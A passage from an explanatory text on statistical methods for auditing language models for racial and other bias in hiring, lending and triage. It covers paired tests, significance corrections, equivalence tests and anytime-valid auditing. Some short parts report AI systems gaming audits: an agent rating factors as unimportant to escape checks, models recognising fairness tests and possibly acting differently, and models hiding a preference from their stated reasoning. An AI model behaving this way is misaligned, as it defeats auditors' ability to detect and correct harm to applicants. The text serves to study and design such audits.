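| Experience | 0.0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Wording of the question | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |

The squared differences add up to 1.00, so the score is 1 − 1.00 ÷ 5 = 0.80. This looks good even though two of the five ratings are far off, which is a reason to also report the factors separately.

Zhang and colleagues tested five models on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks, with three replacements per factor. The average score was 0.965 for arithmetic problems, 0.709 for questions about social bias and 0.458 for common-sense questions. On the bias questions, the models often understated the influence of identity. Estimates for individual factors also changed with the wording of the replacements, so an auditor should try more than one wording.

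An auditor with few queries might concentrate on the factors a model rates as important, but the model could then avoid checks on a factor by rating it at zero. In a simulation, an agent that maximised its expected score did this for 36.9% of factors. When the auditor set aside 10% of the checks for factors chosen regardless of their ratings, about 98% of the agent's ratings were truthful. Real models behaved similarly when they were shown the payoffs, but much less so when they had to work out the incentive themselves.

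This method replaces one factor at a time, so it would assign no influence to either the assets or the home in the housing case. A true explanation can mislead the family in the same way. Arunkumar V collected explanations of denials from 20 models, using systems whose rules were known. For 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one correct reason (mostly for denials with several reasons), the person would still have been denied after fixing everything the explanation cited.

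Mayne and colleagues changed up to two features of a case and tested whether a model's explanation of its original answer helped other models predict its answer to the altered case. Across 18 models and 7,000 altered cases, explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models were wrong. When the task was to predict a person's income, misleading explanations were more common if education or occupation had changed, but not if race, sex or age had.

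## Deciding whether a difference in outputs is real

A perturbation test counts the cases in which the output changed when the auditor changed the input. Some of those outputs might have differed anyway, because many models vary their answers to the same question. The test cases are also only a sample of those the auditor could have chosen. Before relying on the count, the auditor has to show that chance is an unlikely explanation and that the effect is large enough to matter.

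### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the standard method for yes-or-no decisions on pairs. Gao and colleagues used it in their study of 14 models. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo, the 2023 model, favoured the White-sounding name in 953 of its 24,024 pairs and the Black-sounding name in 443, which produced the gap of 2.12 percentage points.

The test starts from the null hypothesis that the name has no systematic effect. If so, each discordant pair is like a coin toss, as likely to favour one name as the other. The 1,396 tosses should then split about 698 each way, with a typical variation of about 19. The actual count of 953 is 255 above that. With *b* and *c* as the two counts of discordant pairs, the test statistic is:

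χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

If the null hypothesis were true, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 almost rules out chance. For GPT-5.4-mini, which split 871 to 904, the statistic is about 0.6.

The other 22,628 pairs don't appear in the formula because two acceptances or two rejections show no preference between the names. If an auditor added 100,000 pairs for jobs where the model accepts everybody, the statistic would still be 186, but the gap would shrink to 0.41 points. An auditor should therefore report both the statistic and the gap, and describe the mix of cases behind them.

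Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the remaining random variation comes mainly from which postings and names they drew. Their test therefore supports a conclusion about similar postings and names, not about every job or applicant.

### Pairs that share a posting or a name

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but Gao and colleagues built four pairs for each of 6,006 job postings. If names affect a model's output more for some job titles than for others, the four pairs from one posting will tend to give similar results. In the extreme case where all four always gave the same result, the 24,024 pairs would provide only as much information as 6,006 independent pairs, and the true margin of error would be twice the calculated one.

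To account for the grouping of pairs by posting, Gao and colleagues resampled whole postings. They drew 6,006 postings at random from their list, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap from all the pairs in those postings. They did this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Treating every pair as independent gives the same interval to two decimal places, so grouping by posting hardly affected the interval for this model.

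Treating related test questions as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty in a result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading-comprehension benchmark that asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance. Paraphrases of a single question raise the same problem, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.

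Names form groups too, since the same name recurs in many pairs. If a model favours one name for reasons unrelated to race, submitting that name more often won't average out the effect. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated nine comparisons between groups on GPT-4.1 after a year to see whether the gaps had changed. With names as the unit of analysis, no single change remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The evidence for a change came from the overall pattern and from an analysis that counted each query separately. Gao and colleagues grouped their pairs by posting, not by name, so a company could reasonably ask whether the gaps they found would hold for a new set of names.

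### Testing many models at once

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. With the usual threshold of 0.05, a test of an unbiased model has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. Across 14 independent tests of unbiased models, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 ÷ 14 = 0.0036. Two of the race results that Gao and colleagues report are no longer significant at this threshold. Gemini-2.5-flash favoured Black-sounding names by 0.37 points (p = 0.041), and Grok-4.1-fast favoured them by 0.40 points (p = 0.019).

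The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *k* with 0.05 × *k* ÷ 14. Grok-4.1-fast ranks ninth and its p-value is below the threshold of 0.032, so its gap would count as significant after all. Gemini-2.5-flash ranks tenth and its p-value is just above the threshold of 0.036. Since the choice of method can determine whether a gap counts as significant, the auditor should choose the method before seeing the data.

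The auditor also has to decide which tests to count when correcting for multiple comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for every comparison the user runs, including any the user might prefer to leave out of a report. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, treat each company as a separate audit and correct only for multiple tests within that audit. Under that rule, an audit of Grok alone would use the 0.05 threshold, and Grok's p-value of 0.019 would be statistically significant. But an auditor who chose Grok because it stood out among 14 models would need fresh data to justify using that threshold.

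### What the test could have found

The power of a test is its chance of finding an effect of a given size. Its detection floor is the smallest effect it could reliably find, which by convention means with 80% power. For McNemar's test, the floor is roughly:

floor ≈ (*z*₁ + *z*₂) × √(*d* ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the share that are discordant. *z*₁ depends on the significance threshold (1.96 for a threshold of 0.05), and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) calculated the floor for tests in which 20% of pairs are discordant. They typically screened each model for 30 to 190 possible biases, so their threshold was often close to 0.001 after correction for multiple testing.

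| Pairs | Floor at a threshold of 0.05 (points) | Floor at a threshold of 0.001 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| 400 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 800 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 1,600 | 3.1 | 4.6 |

Halving the smallest gap that a test can reliably detect takes four times as many pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in only 5.8% of pairs, which makes a gap easier to detect, but an auditor would still need about 1,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of finding its 2.12-point gap. Finding no significant gap in 200 pairs would be very weak evidence against a bias of that size.

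Repeating each query also raises power when the model's answers vary. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, used 12 matched sets of applications in each domain. With two runs of each set, the test had a 33% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). Three runs raised that chance to 48%, and 36 sets with three runs would raise it to 97%. With 12 sets and three runs, the test had a 92% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations. The benchmark's null results for lending and medical triage are therefore good evidence against large effects but weak evidence against moderate ones.

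These calculations rest on assumptions about the data, so an auditor should also check the test with a planted control, a disparity of known size added to the test data. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this in an audit of five models in hiring, lending and triage. When they planted a disparity of 0.50 in the triage rankings, the analysis estimated it at 0.48. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.10 at 0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.22, so the test could not distinguish that disparity from zero. The analysis reliably recovered disparities of 0.25 or more, but the effects in dispute were smaller than that.

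*A Calibrated Instrument* recommends the opposite check, which is to compare two samples of the same model's answers to the same inputs. Any difference between the samples is due to chance, so a test that often reports a real difference is raising false alarms.

### Showing that a gap is small

A non-significant result can't establish that a model treats groups alike, because a small enough test will find no significant difference in almost any model. To establish that, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor states in advance the largest gap that would be negligible, called the margin, then tests whether the data rule out a gap that large in either direction. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. At the 5% level, the model passes if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus the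 margin and plus the margin.

McNemar's test found no significant race gap for either GPT-5.4-mini or Claude 3 Haiku, but only GPT-5.4-mini passes an equivalence test with a margin of half a point. Its gap was −0.14 points (95% interval −0.48 to +0.21), while Claude 3 Haiku's was −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02). With a margin of one point, even GPT-4o-mini passes, although its gap of −0.61 was highly significant. The data show that GPT-4o-mini's bias is real but smaller than one point.

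The choice of margin is therefore open to dispute. One response is to report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different kind of test. The published counts support a race gap below about 0.43 points for GPT-5.4-mini and below about 0.68 for Claude 3 Haiku.

Vohra and Ravikiran took their margin from an earlier study of charitable aid, which had reported that models ranked some minority applicants lower, by up to 0.067 of a position in a list of four. None of their own 36 main comparisons showed a significant gap, but their first hiring result was too imprecise to rule out an effect that small. They collected 12,000 more ranked candidates and could then exclude any hiring penalty above 0.052 positions. They could exclude only penalties above 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so the reported effect might still exist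 there. They decided to extend the hiring test after seeing the first result, but they disclosed this, kept the extension separate from the main analysis and set the margin beforehand.

An equivalence test also gives a company a reason to supply enough data. If a model passes unless the auditor finds a significant gap, the company benefits from a small test. Huang and Hooker argue that the company should instead have to show that its gap lies within the regulator's tolerance. Under their protocol, the model passes if the whole confidence interval is inside the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is outside. If the interval straddles the limit, the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

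### When a real gap matters

A test statistic can be large because the sample is large, even if the effect is small. If GPT-3.5-turbo had been tested on a hundredth as many pairs, with the same proportions, it would have favoured the White-sounding name in about ten pairs and the Black-sounding name in about four. The statistic would have fallen from 186 to about 1.8, which is not significant.

A difference can be statistically significant but small, as Huang and Hooker show in a test of premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. They looked for proxy discrimination, in which a pricing factor stands in for race, by measuring how much the weight on that factor changed when they added race to the statistical model. The change was significant for all 34 insurers but exceeded 10%, the minimum they had set for a meaningful change, for only 16. A regulator could choose a different minimum.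 Because the data covered postcodes rather than individual customers, they present the result as a demonstration of the method and not as a verdict on any insurer.

The practical effect of a gap depends on how many people the system screens. A gap of 2.12 percentage points means about 21 fewer acceptances for every 1,000 applicants with Black-sounding names, or about 21,200 fewer for every million.

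The legal effect of a difference in outputs depends on the claim. GPT-3.5-turbo's impact ratio of 0.98 gives little support to a claim of disparate impact, but even a small gap is evidence of disparate treatment if it is statistically significant. An auditor should therefore report the size of the gap and its confidence interval alongside the p-value, so that a court or regulator can apply its own threshold.

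### Comparing answers in free text

McNemar's test requires a yes-or-no decision, but many systems write advice or assessments in prose. If a tester changes the patient's name in a medical query and the wording of the answer changes, the wording might have changed even with the original name. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose collecting many answers to each version of the input and comparing the two sets. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, requires only black-box access to the model.

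The auditor collects *k* answers to the original input and *k* to the altered one. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor uses these lists to calculate two sets of similarity scores. The first set compares answers to the original input with each other, which shows how much the model's answers vary when the input stays the same. The second compares answers to the original input with answers to the altered one.

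The effect size, *ω*, measures how far apart the two sets of scores are. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Random variation alone will usually make *ω* greater than zero, so the auditor needs to know how large *ω* would be if the change to the input had no effect.

To find out, the auditor pools all 2*k* answers, shuffles them into two random groups and recalculates *ω*. After *B* shuffles, the p-value is:

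p = (1 + number of shuffles with *ω* at least as large as the original) ÷ (1 + *B*)

If 12 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the original *ω*, the p-value is 13 ÷ 1,000, or 0.013. Shuffling reuses answers that the auditor already has, so it requires no further queries.

In one demonstration, Rauba and colleagues asked several models a healthcare question and added an instruction to play a role. They expected medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and unrelated roles to alter them. GPT-4 mostly fitted that pattern, with a non-significant *ω* of 0.22 for the role of doctor and a significant *ω* of 0.32 for the role of comedian. The smaller models did not fit the pattern.

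A second demonstration concerned advice on heart disease. Some changes to the patient's details, such as a new name, should not have affected the recommendation, while others, such as a cholesterol level that moved the patient into a different risk group, should have. When Rauba and colleagues set the threshold so that it flagged 5% of the irrelevant changes, it flagged only 23% of the relevant ones for Mistral-7B, the best of the eight models tested, all now old, and 4% for GPT-3.5. We can't tell from these figures whether the models ignored most of the relevant changes or the test missed their responses.

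A significant result shows that the answers changed in meaning, but not whether they became worse for the patient. A non-significant result means only that the test found no shift using this embedding model. If the embedding model places "recommend surgery" close to "do not recommend surgery", the test could miss the change that matters most. Rauba and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to the choice of embedding model and that effects were harder to detect in long prompts.

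Auditors can instead ask another AI model to grade each answer, but the grader adds error of its own. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they did not account for the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions. Collecting more answers narrows the reported interval but doesn't remove this error, so the reported figure may still be wrong.

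### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose an auditor checks the p-value after every 100 pairs and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts how McPherson, a medical statistician, calculated the size of this effect. Ten checks raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%, and lowering the threshold to 0.0107 at each check brings it back to 5%. An auditor who keeps checking forever is certain to find a "significant" result, even if the model is unbiased.

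If the auditor can plan the checks in advance, an adjusted threshold is enough. Arcuschin and colleagues used very strict thresholds at the early checks and relaxed them as data accumulated. They also stopped testing any suspected bias that was unlikely to reach significance. Together, these rules saved about a third of the queries.

Anytime-valid methods remove the need for a schedule. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a sceptic who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the system is unfair. For a paired test on names, the sceptic's wealth after each pair would be:

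new wealth = old wealth × [1 + *λ* × (White-sounding result − Black-sounding result)]

Each result is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and *λ* is the size of the bet. With *λ* at 0.3, the sceptic's wealth is multiplied by 1.3 when the model accepts only the White-sounding name in a pair, and by 0.7 when it accepts only the other name. Pairs with matching decisions leave the wealth unchanged. If the model is fair, the gains and losses balance on average, and the chance that the sceptic's wealth *ever* reaches 1 ÷ *α* is at most *α*. For a 5% error rate, the auditor can therefore declare the model unfair once the sceptic's wealth reaches 20.

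This guarantee covers every moment of the audit, so the auditor can check after each pair, stop at any point or continue later. The auditor may adjust *λ* based on earlier results but must set it before seeing the next one. If the pairs were independent and split as they did for GPT-3.5-turbo, a constant bet of 0.3 would typically reach 20 after about 45 discordant pairs, or roughly 800 pairs in all. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses anytime-valid testing to check whether a model still behaves like an earlier version.

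Auditors also choose which cases to examine next based on what they have already found. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends the betting method to such audits by testing two hypotheses. The "model's null" is that the system meets a minimum score in every subgroup above a certain size. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's search will find a failing subgroup within a set number of cases. Rejecting the model's null shows that the system has a weakness, and rejecting the auditor's null means that the system has passed this particular audit.

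Suppose the minimum accuracy is 83% and the auditor bets that a subgroup's accuracy is 63%. After each case, the auditor multiplies the evidence against the null hypothesis (that the model meets the minimum for this subgroup) by the probability of the result at 63% accuracy divided by its probability at 83%. An error multiplies the evidence by 0.37 ÷ 0.17, or about 2.2, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.63 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.76. If the subgroup's true accuracy is 58%, the evidence will typically reach 20 after about 18 cases.

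Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the 83% minimum, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor, which learned from each result, focused on the weak categories and could show that the system failed. In the best cases across their experiments, Zhou and colleagues reached a conclusion after about 20 observations.

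An audit can stop early if it finds a weakness, but it cannot stop early to declare a pass. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully reject the auditor's null hypothesis before the budget runs out, because the auditor might still find a failure in the remaining cases.

Zhou and colleagues show that passing an audit supports the claim that a system has no weakness only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failing subgroup that exists. In simulations with a known weakness, auditors who followed a fixed plan often missed it and passed the system. The statistics were correct for the audits performed, but a reader could easily have taken the result as proof that the system had no weakness.

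## Whether a paired test measures what it claims to

A significance test can show that swapping names changed a model's decisions, but not that race was the reason, because names also carry other information, such as a person's likely social class. The format of the question can also create or hide a difference, and a model may answer differently if it detects that it is being tested.

### What a name signals besides race

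Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, ran five surveys in which 11,530 people in the United States were asked what they assumed about others from their names. The surveys covered 1,000 full names. Respondents expected people with White or Asian names to have the most education and income, followed by people with Black names and then people with Hispanic names. One survey also stated the person's degree. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class, although the gap was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

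Picking names that signal race clearly can make the problem worse. Gaddis (2017) found that people are less likely to identify a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers tend to choose it (Jalen, Nia) than if less educated Black mothers do (DaShawn, Tanisha). An auditor who keeps only the most recognisable names will therefore tend to keep names that also suggest a less educated family. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, had people rate 336 first names on 26 characteristics and found wide differences even among names associated with the same race and gender.

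It is less clear how much these associations affect decisions. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge contrary evidence from Butler and Homola's *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, which used an audit with many aliases to check whether people were responding to race or to something else. Language models do at least make the associations. When *AgentFairBench* asked models what they inferred from its names, they almost always identified the intended race, and their guesses about socioeconomic status varied with race.

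Names also differ in how language models split them into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. "Emily" may be one token and "Emilee" two. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined 7,469 common first names and the tokenizers of 12 models. At least one tokenizer kept 47.2% of names associated with White people whole, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. Nayeem and Rafiei then compared whole and split names within the same racial and gender group, and found systematic differences in how the models internally represented qualities such as competence and trustworthiness. They don't claim that the splitting causes these differences, since models may also have seen some names more often in training.

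An auditor can check for such effects by also swapping names within a group. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) did this with a model that matches search queries to documents. Swapping names across races shifted the results only 1.09 times as much as swapping names of the same race. Without the same-race swaps, an auditor might have attributed the whole shift to race.

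Even a well-chosen set of names tests only one way a model can learn a person's race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through a first name, dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and measured how each cue changed the answers. When the type of cue was the same, the changes for Black and White users were almost perfectly correlated (about 0.98). When the race was the same but the type of cue differed, the correlation was lower (about 0.66). Names usually revealed little or no racial gap, while dialect and explicit labels often did. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues showed an advantage for Black users and others showed a disadvantage. Finding no racial gap with names is therefore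 weak evidence that a system treats applicants equally if it also reads their cover letters or chats with them.

### Whether race can change while all else stays the same

Some philosophers of discrimination object to the logic of the paired test. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) disputes the idea that race works like a drug in a clinical trial, which a researcher can give to one of two otherwise identical candidates. Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is a social status created by a history that includes slavery, immigration law and segregation. This status affects how others interpret everything else about a person, including their qualifications. Two people of different races with the same résumé therefore do not differ only in race.

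Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a man and a woman who apply for jobs with identical résumés, wearing identical skirts. The skirt means something different on each of them. If employers reject the man more often, the experiment can't show whether that counts as sex discrimination, because the answer depends on what a workplace can fairly expect of men and women.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make the objection more formal. Causal models assume modularity, meaning that each link between a cause and its effect could change without disturbing the other links. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The overall gap arose because more women had applied to the competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. The usual causal diagram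 separates a direct effect of sex on admission from an indirect effect through choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, the analyst changes the applicant's sex while holding the department fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to be a man or a woman in a given society. If so, the analyst has no separate attribute to change while holding all of these fixed.

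Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, argues that paired tests don't need to change anybody's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan could study racial discrimination by changing the name on a résumé because employers treat a name as a signal of race. The test only has to show that the signal changed the decision. Weinberger accepts that social facts and moral judgements determine what counts as a signal of race, but says the causal test still works once the researcher has settled that question.

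In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond to a similar defence, that these experiments measure the effect of *perceived* race. They agree that researchers can test for discrimination. But someone who perceives a candidate as Black may, in the same moment, form beliefs about the candidate's income or criminal record. A researcher who controls for those beliefs has decided that acting on them is not racial discrimination, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend such decisions.

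If a hiring tool marks down "Lakisha" because it associates the name with poverty, the vendor could say that the tool responded to class. That may not be a defence, since disparate treatment includes acting on beliefs about a racial group's productivity. The auditor can also test the explanation by adding White-sounding names that people associate with poverty. The class explanation becomes more plausible if the tool marks those names down equally, and looks much weaker if it doesn't.

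### When the format of the question affects the result

Published audits of language models disagree about which groups the models favour. Of the eight earlier audits listed in *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), two found that models favoured women or minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. The audits used different models, profiles and questions, so comparing them can't show what caused the disagreement. Lukk suspected an instrument effect, meaning a change in the result caused by how the question is asked rather than by the attribute being tested.

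Lukk gave 14 models 600 appeals for charitable aid in several formats. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When they ranked appeals side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below White claimants and Hispanic claimants 0.044 below, though the Hispanic result was not quite statistically significant. The rankings showed no difference between Black and White claimants.

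In a third task, the models divided $10,000 among the claimants. When the appeals differed only in names that signalled race, the typical model always gave everyone the same amount. Lukk then disguised the comparison by giving each claimant a different story. Equal division fell to 2% of cases, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. This average ignores which group each model favoured, so part of the rise could be random variation that equal division had suppressed. Even the larger gap was small compared with the effect of the claimant's story, since people whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more than people whose own choices had caused it.

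Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, two with downloadable weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three without (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra). For each domain, they took 12 profiles without names from *AgentFairBench* and added the same 40 names Lukk had used. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applications in groups of four.

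Some ranking requests were transparent, with one application repeated under four names. Others were disguised, with four applications of different quality. Vohra and Ravikiran balanced the disguised requests with a design that works like this, where A to D are the applications:

| Request | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, White | B, Black | C, Hispanic | D, Asian |
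| 2 | B, Hispanic | A, Asian | D, White | C, Black |
| 3 | C, Asian | D, Hispanic | A, Black | B, White |
| 4 | D, Black | C, White | B, Asian | A, Hispanic |

Each request compares applicants who differ in more than race. But across the four requests, each race appears equally often with each application and in each position, so neither application quality nor order can favour a group on average.

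The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 comparisons Vohra and Ravikiran had planned (four groups in three domains and three formats) remained significant after correction. In hiring, applications with Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White-sounding names, about half of Lukk's figure. This difference is compatible with a small real advantage, and lending showed a similar difference. Yes-or-no hiring decisions differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

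Their equivalence tests rule out a rating advantage as large as Lukk's in all three domains, but they rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's only in hiring.

The planted controls give weaker support because the analysis reliably recovered only disparities larger than those in dispute. Planting a disparity in the results also tests only the analysis. It can't show whether the models detected the names, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure.

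The order of the candidates had a clearer effect. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.18. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the rankings. The estimates are too uncertain to be sure that position mattered more, but an auditor who always listed the White-sounding name first could have mistaken the effect of position for racial bias.

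### An error inside the audit

Vohra and Ravikiran also made the kind of mistake that paired tests are meant to prevent. They reworded the rating instruction in two ways and reran part of the hiring test. With the first new wording, applications with Black-sounding names averaged 3.01 and those with White-sounding names averaged 3.43. The averages had been nearly equal under the original wording, so the new wording seemed to have created a large bias.

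They then checked which applications each group of names had received. Under the original wording, the applications that now had Black-sounding names had averaged 2.96, and those that now had White-sounding names had averaged 3.39. This difference in quality accounted for the whole gap. It arose because the schedule assigned names in a regular cycle and the numbers shared a common factor, so each application kept receiving names from the same subset.

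When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the apparent effect shrank from −0.32 standard deviations to −0.01. They also reran the test with every application assigned equally to each group, and again found no effect. No significance test would have caught the original error, because the difference in scores was real.

### Why other studies found gaps

Lukk's materials may explain part of the disagreement. Vohra and Ravikiran ran the original aid appeals on their own five models and found effects in the same directions as Lukk's, but both intervals included zero. They also allowed the models to give tied ranks. A model that must rank identical applications can base the order only on the names or positions, so some of the published reversal may come from forbidding ties.

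The small number of profiles is another possible reason. Gao and colleagues used thousands of job postings and found that seven models clearly favoured Black-sounding names. For the models and profiles that Vohra and Ravikiran tested, the hiring decisions rule out an average gap as large as even the smallest found in those seven models. But a model that easily accepts seven of 12 applicants and easily rejects the other five has no borderline cases in which a name could change the decision.

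A finer scale can reveal smaller differences. *AgentFairBench* used the same set of profiles but asked for hiring scores from 0 to 100. It found small but significant differences in four combinations of model and prompt, and names that suggested a White man scored lowest each time. Realistic detail may also matter. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Karvonen and Marks in which models favoured female and Black candidates in realistic hiring tests without mentioning this in their reasoning.

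Studies also differ in the task they use. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found stereotyping when 19 models annotated short biographies that differed only in the name. This doesn't contradict a null result for decisions, since *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) found that the status a model associates with a name poorly predicts its decisions.

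### Whether models recognise the test

After the main test, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request had been for. One version offered five answers, including "a test of fairness or demographic bias". The other let the model answer in its own words. The table shows how often the models identified the request as a fairness or bias test.

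| Ranking request | Choosing from a list | In their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The models nearly always recognised the transparent test. Whether they appeared to recognise the disguised one depends on how they were asked. The 70% figure is weak evidence of recognition, because models chose the same answer slightly more often when the request contained no racial comparison. Offering them the answer probably suggested it. When the models judged a single application, as in many paired tests, and described the request in their own words, none called it a fairness test.

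Other research has also found that results depend on the question used to probe the model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Questions that worked well for one model could perform close to chance for another. The transcripts came from general tests of AI systems, not discrimination audits.

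A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that when models said in their reasoning that they were being tested, this had little effect on what they did. Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements went with safer behaviour across models, and made one model refuse more requests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

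Most of this work concerns harmful requests, so it is indirect evidence about hiring or lending. Lukk suggests that recognition could explain why models divided the money equally in transparent comparisons. The models might also have learned the right response from similar bias tests in their training data, or equal division might be the correct answer when two people have the same need.

The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study gave tied ranks to every set of otherwise identical applications, including those that differed only in a hobby, so the ties were not specific to race. But the models also recognised nearly all of these requests as tests, so the results don't show whether the ties came from that recognition or from the matching content. Either way, a tie between matching applications doesn't show how a model would rank applications with different content.

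### Designing a test that can withstand these objections

An auditor should test in the product's format and at least one other. If a recruiter's tool ranks candidates, the main test should have it rank applications of different quality so that the comparison isn't obvious. Separate yes-or-no decisions on the same applications would show whether the finding depends on ranking. If the results differ, the auditor should report both and limit each conclusion to the format that produced it.

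Each group needs several names, as Young and Matthews recommend, and the groups' names should match as closely as possible on perceived class. Swapping names within a group shows how much the result varies when race stays the same. The auditor should also ask the model, in a separate session, what race it infers from each name, because a null result means little if the model did not associate the names with the intended races.

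Every group should appear equally often in each position and with each application. The auditor has to check the data for this balance, since failed requests or a smaller follow-up test can upset it. For any subset on which a reported result is based, the auditor should compare the average baseline scores of the applications assigned to each group. If the averages differ, the groups can be compared only on the applications they share.

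A disparity planted as a control should be as small as the one in dispute. If the parties disagree about a penalty of 0.07 positions, recovering a planted disparity of 0.50 shows only that the analysis can find one about seven times as large. An auditor who can't recover a planted disparity of 0.07 needs more data before reporting that the system treats the groups alike.

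## Repeating a test and recording it

Vohra and Ravikiran could trace the false gap in their own audit because they knew which application had carried which name in every request. An outside expert checking an audit needs the same kind of record and a system on which to rerun the test.

People call a result "reproducible" in three senses. One is a rerun, in which an expert sends the same inputs to the same version of the system to check the original auditor's work. Missing materials often prevent a rerun, and so does the withdrawal of a model. Keita and colleagues, for example, had to leave GPT-3.5 out of their second experiment because it was no longer available.

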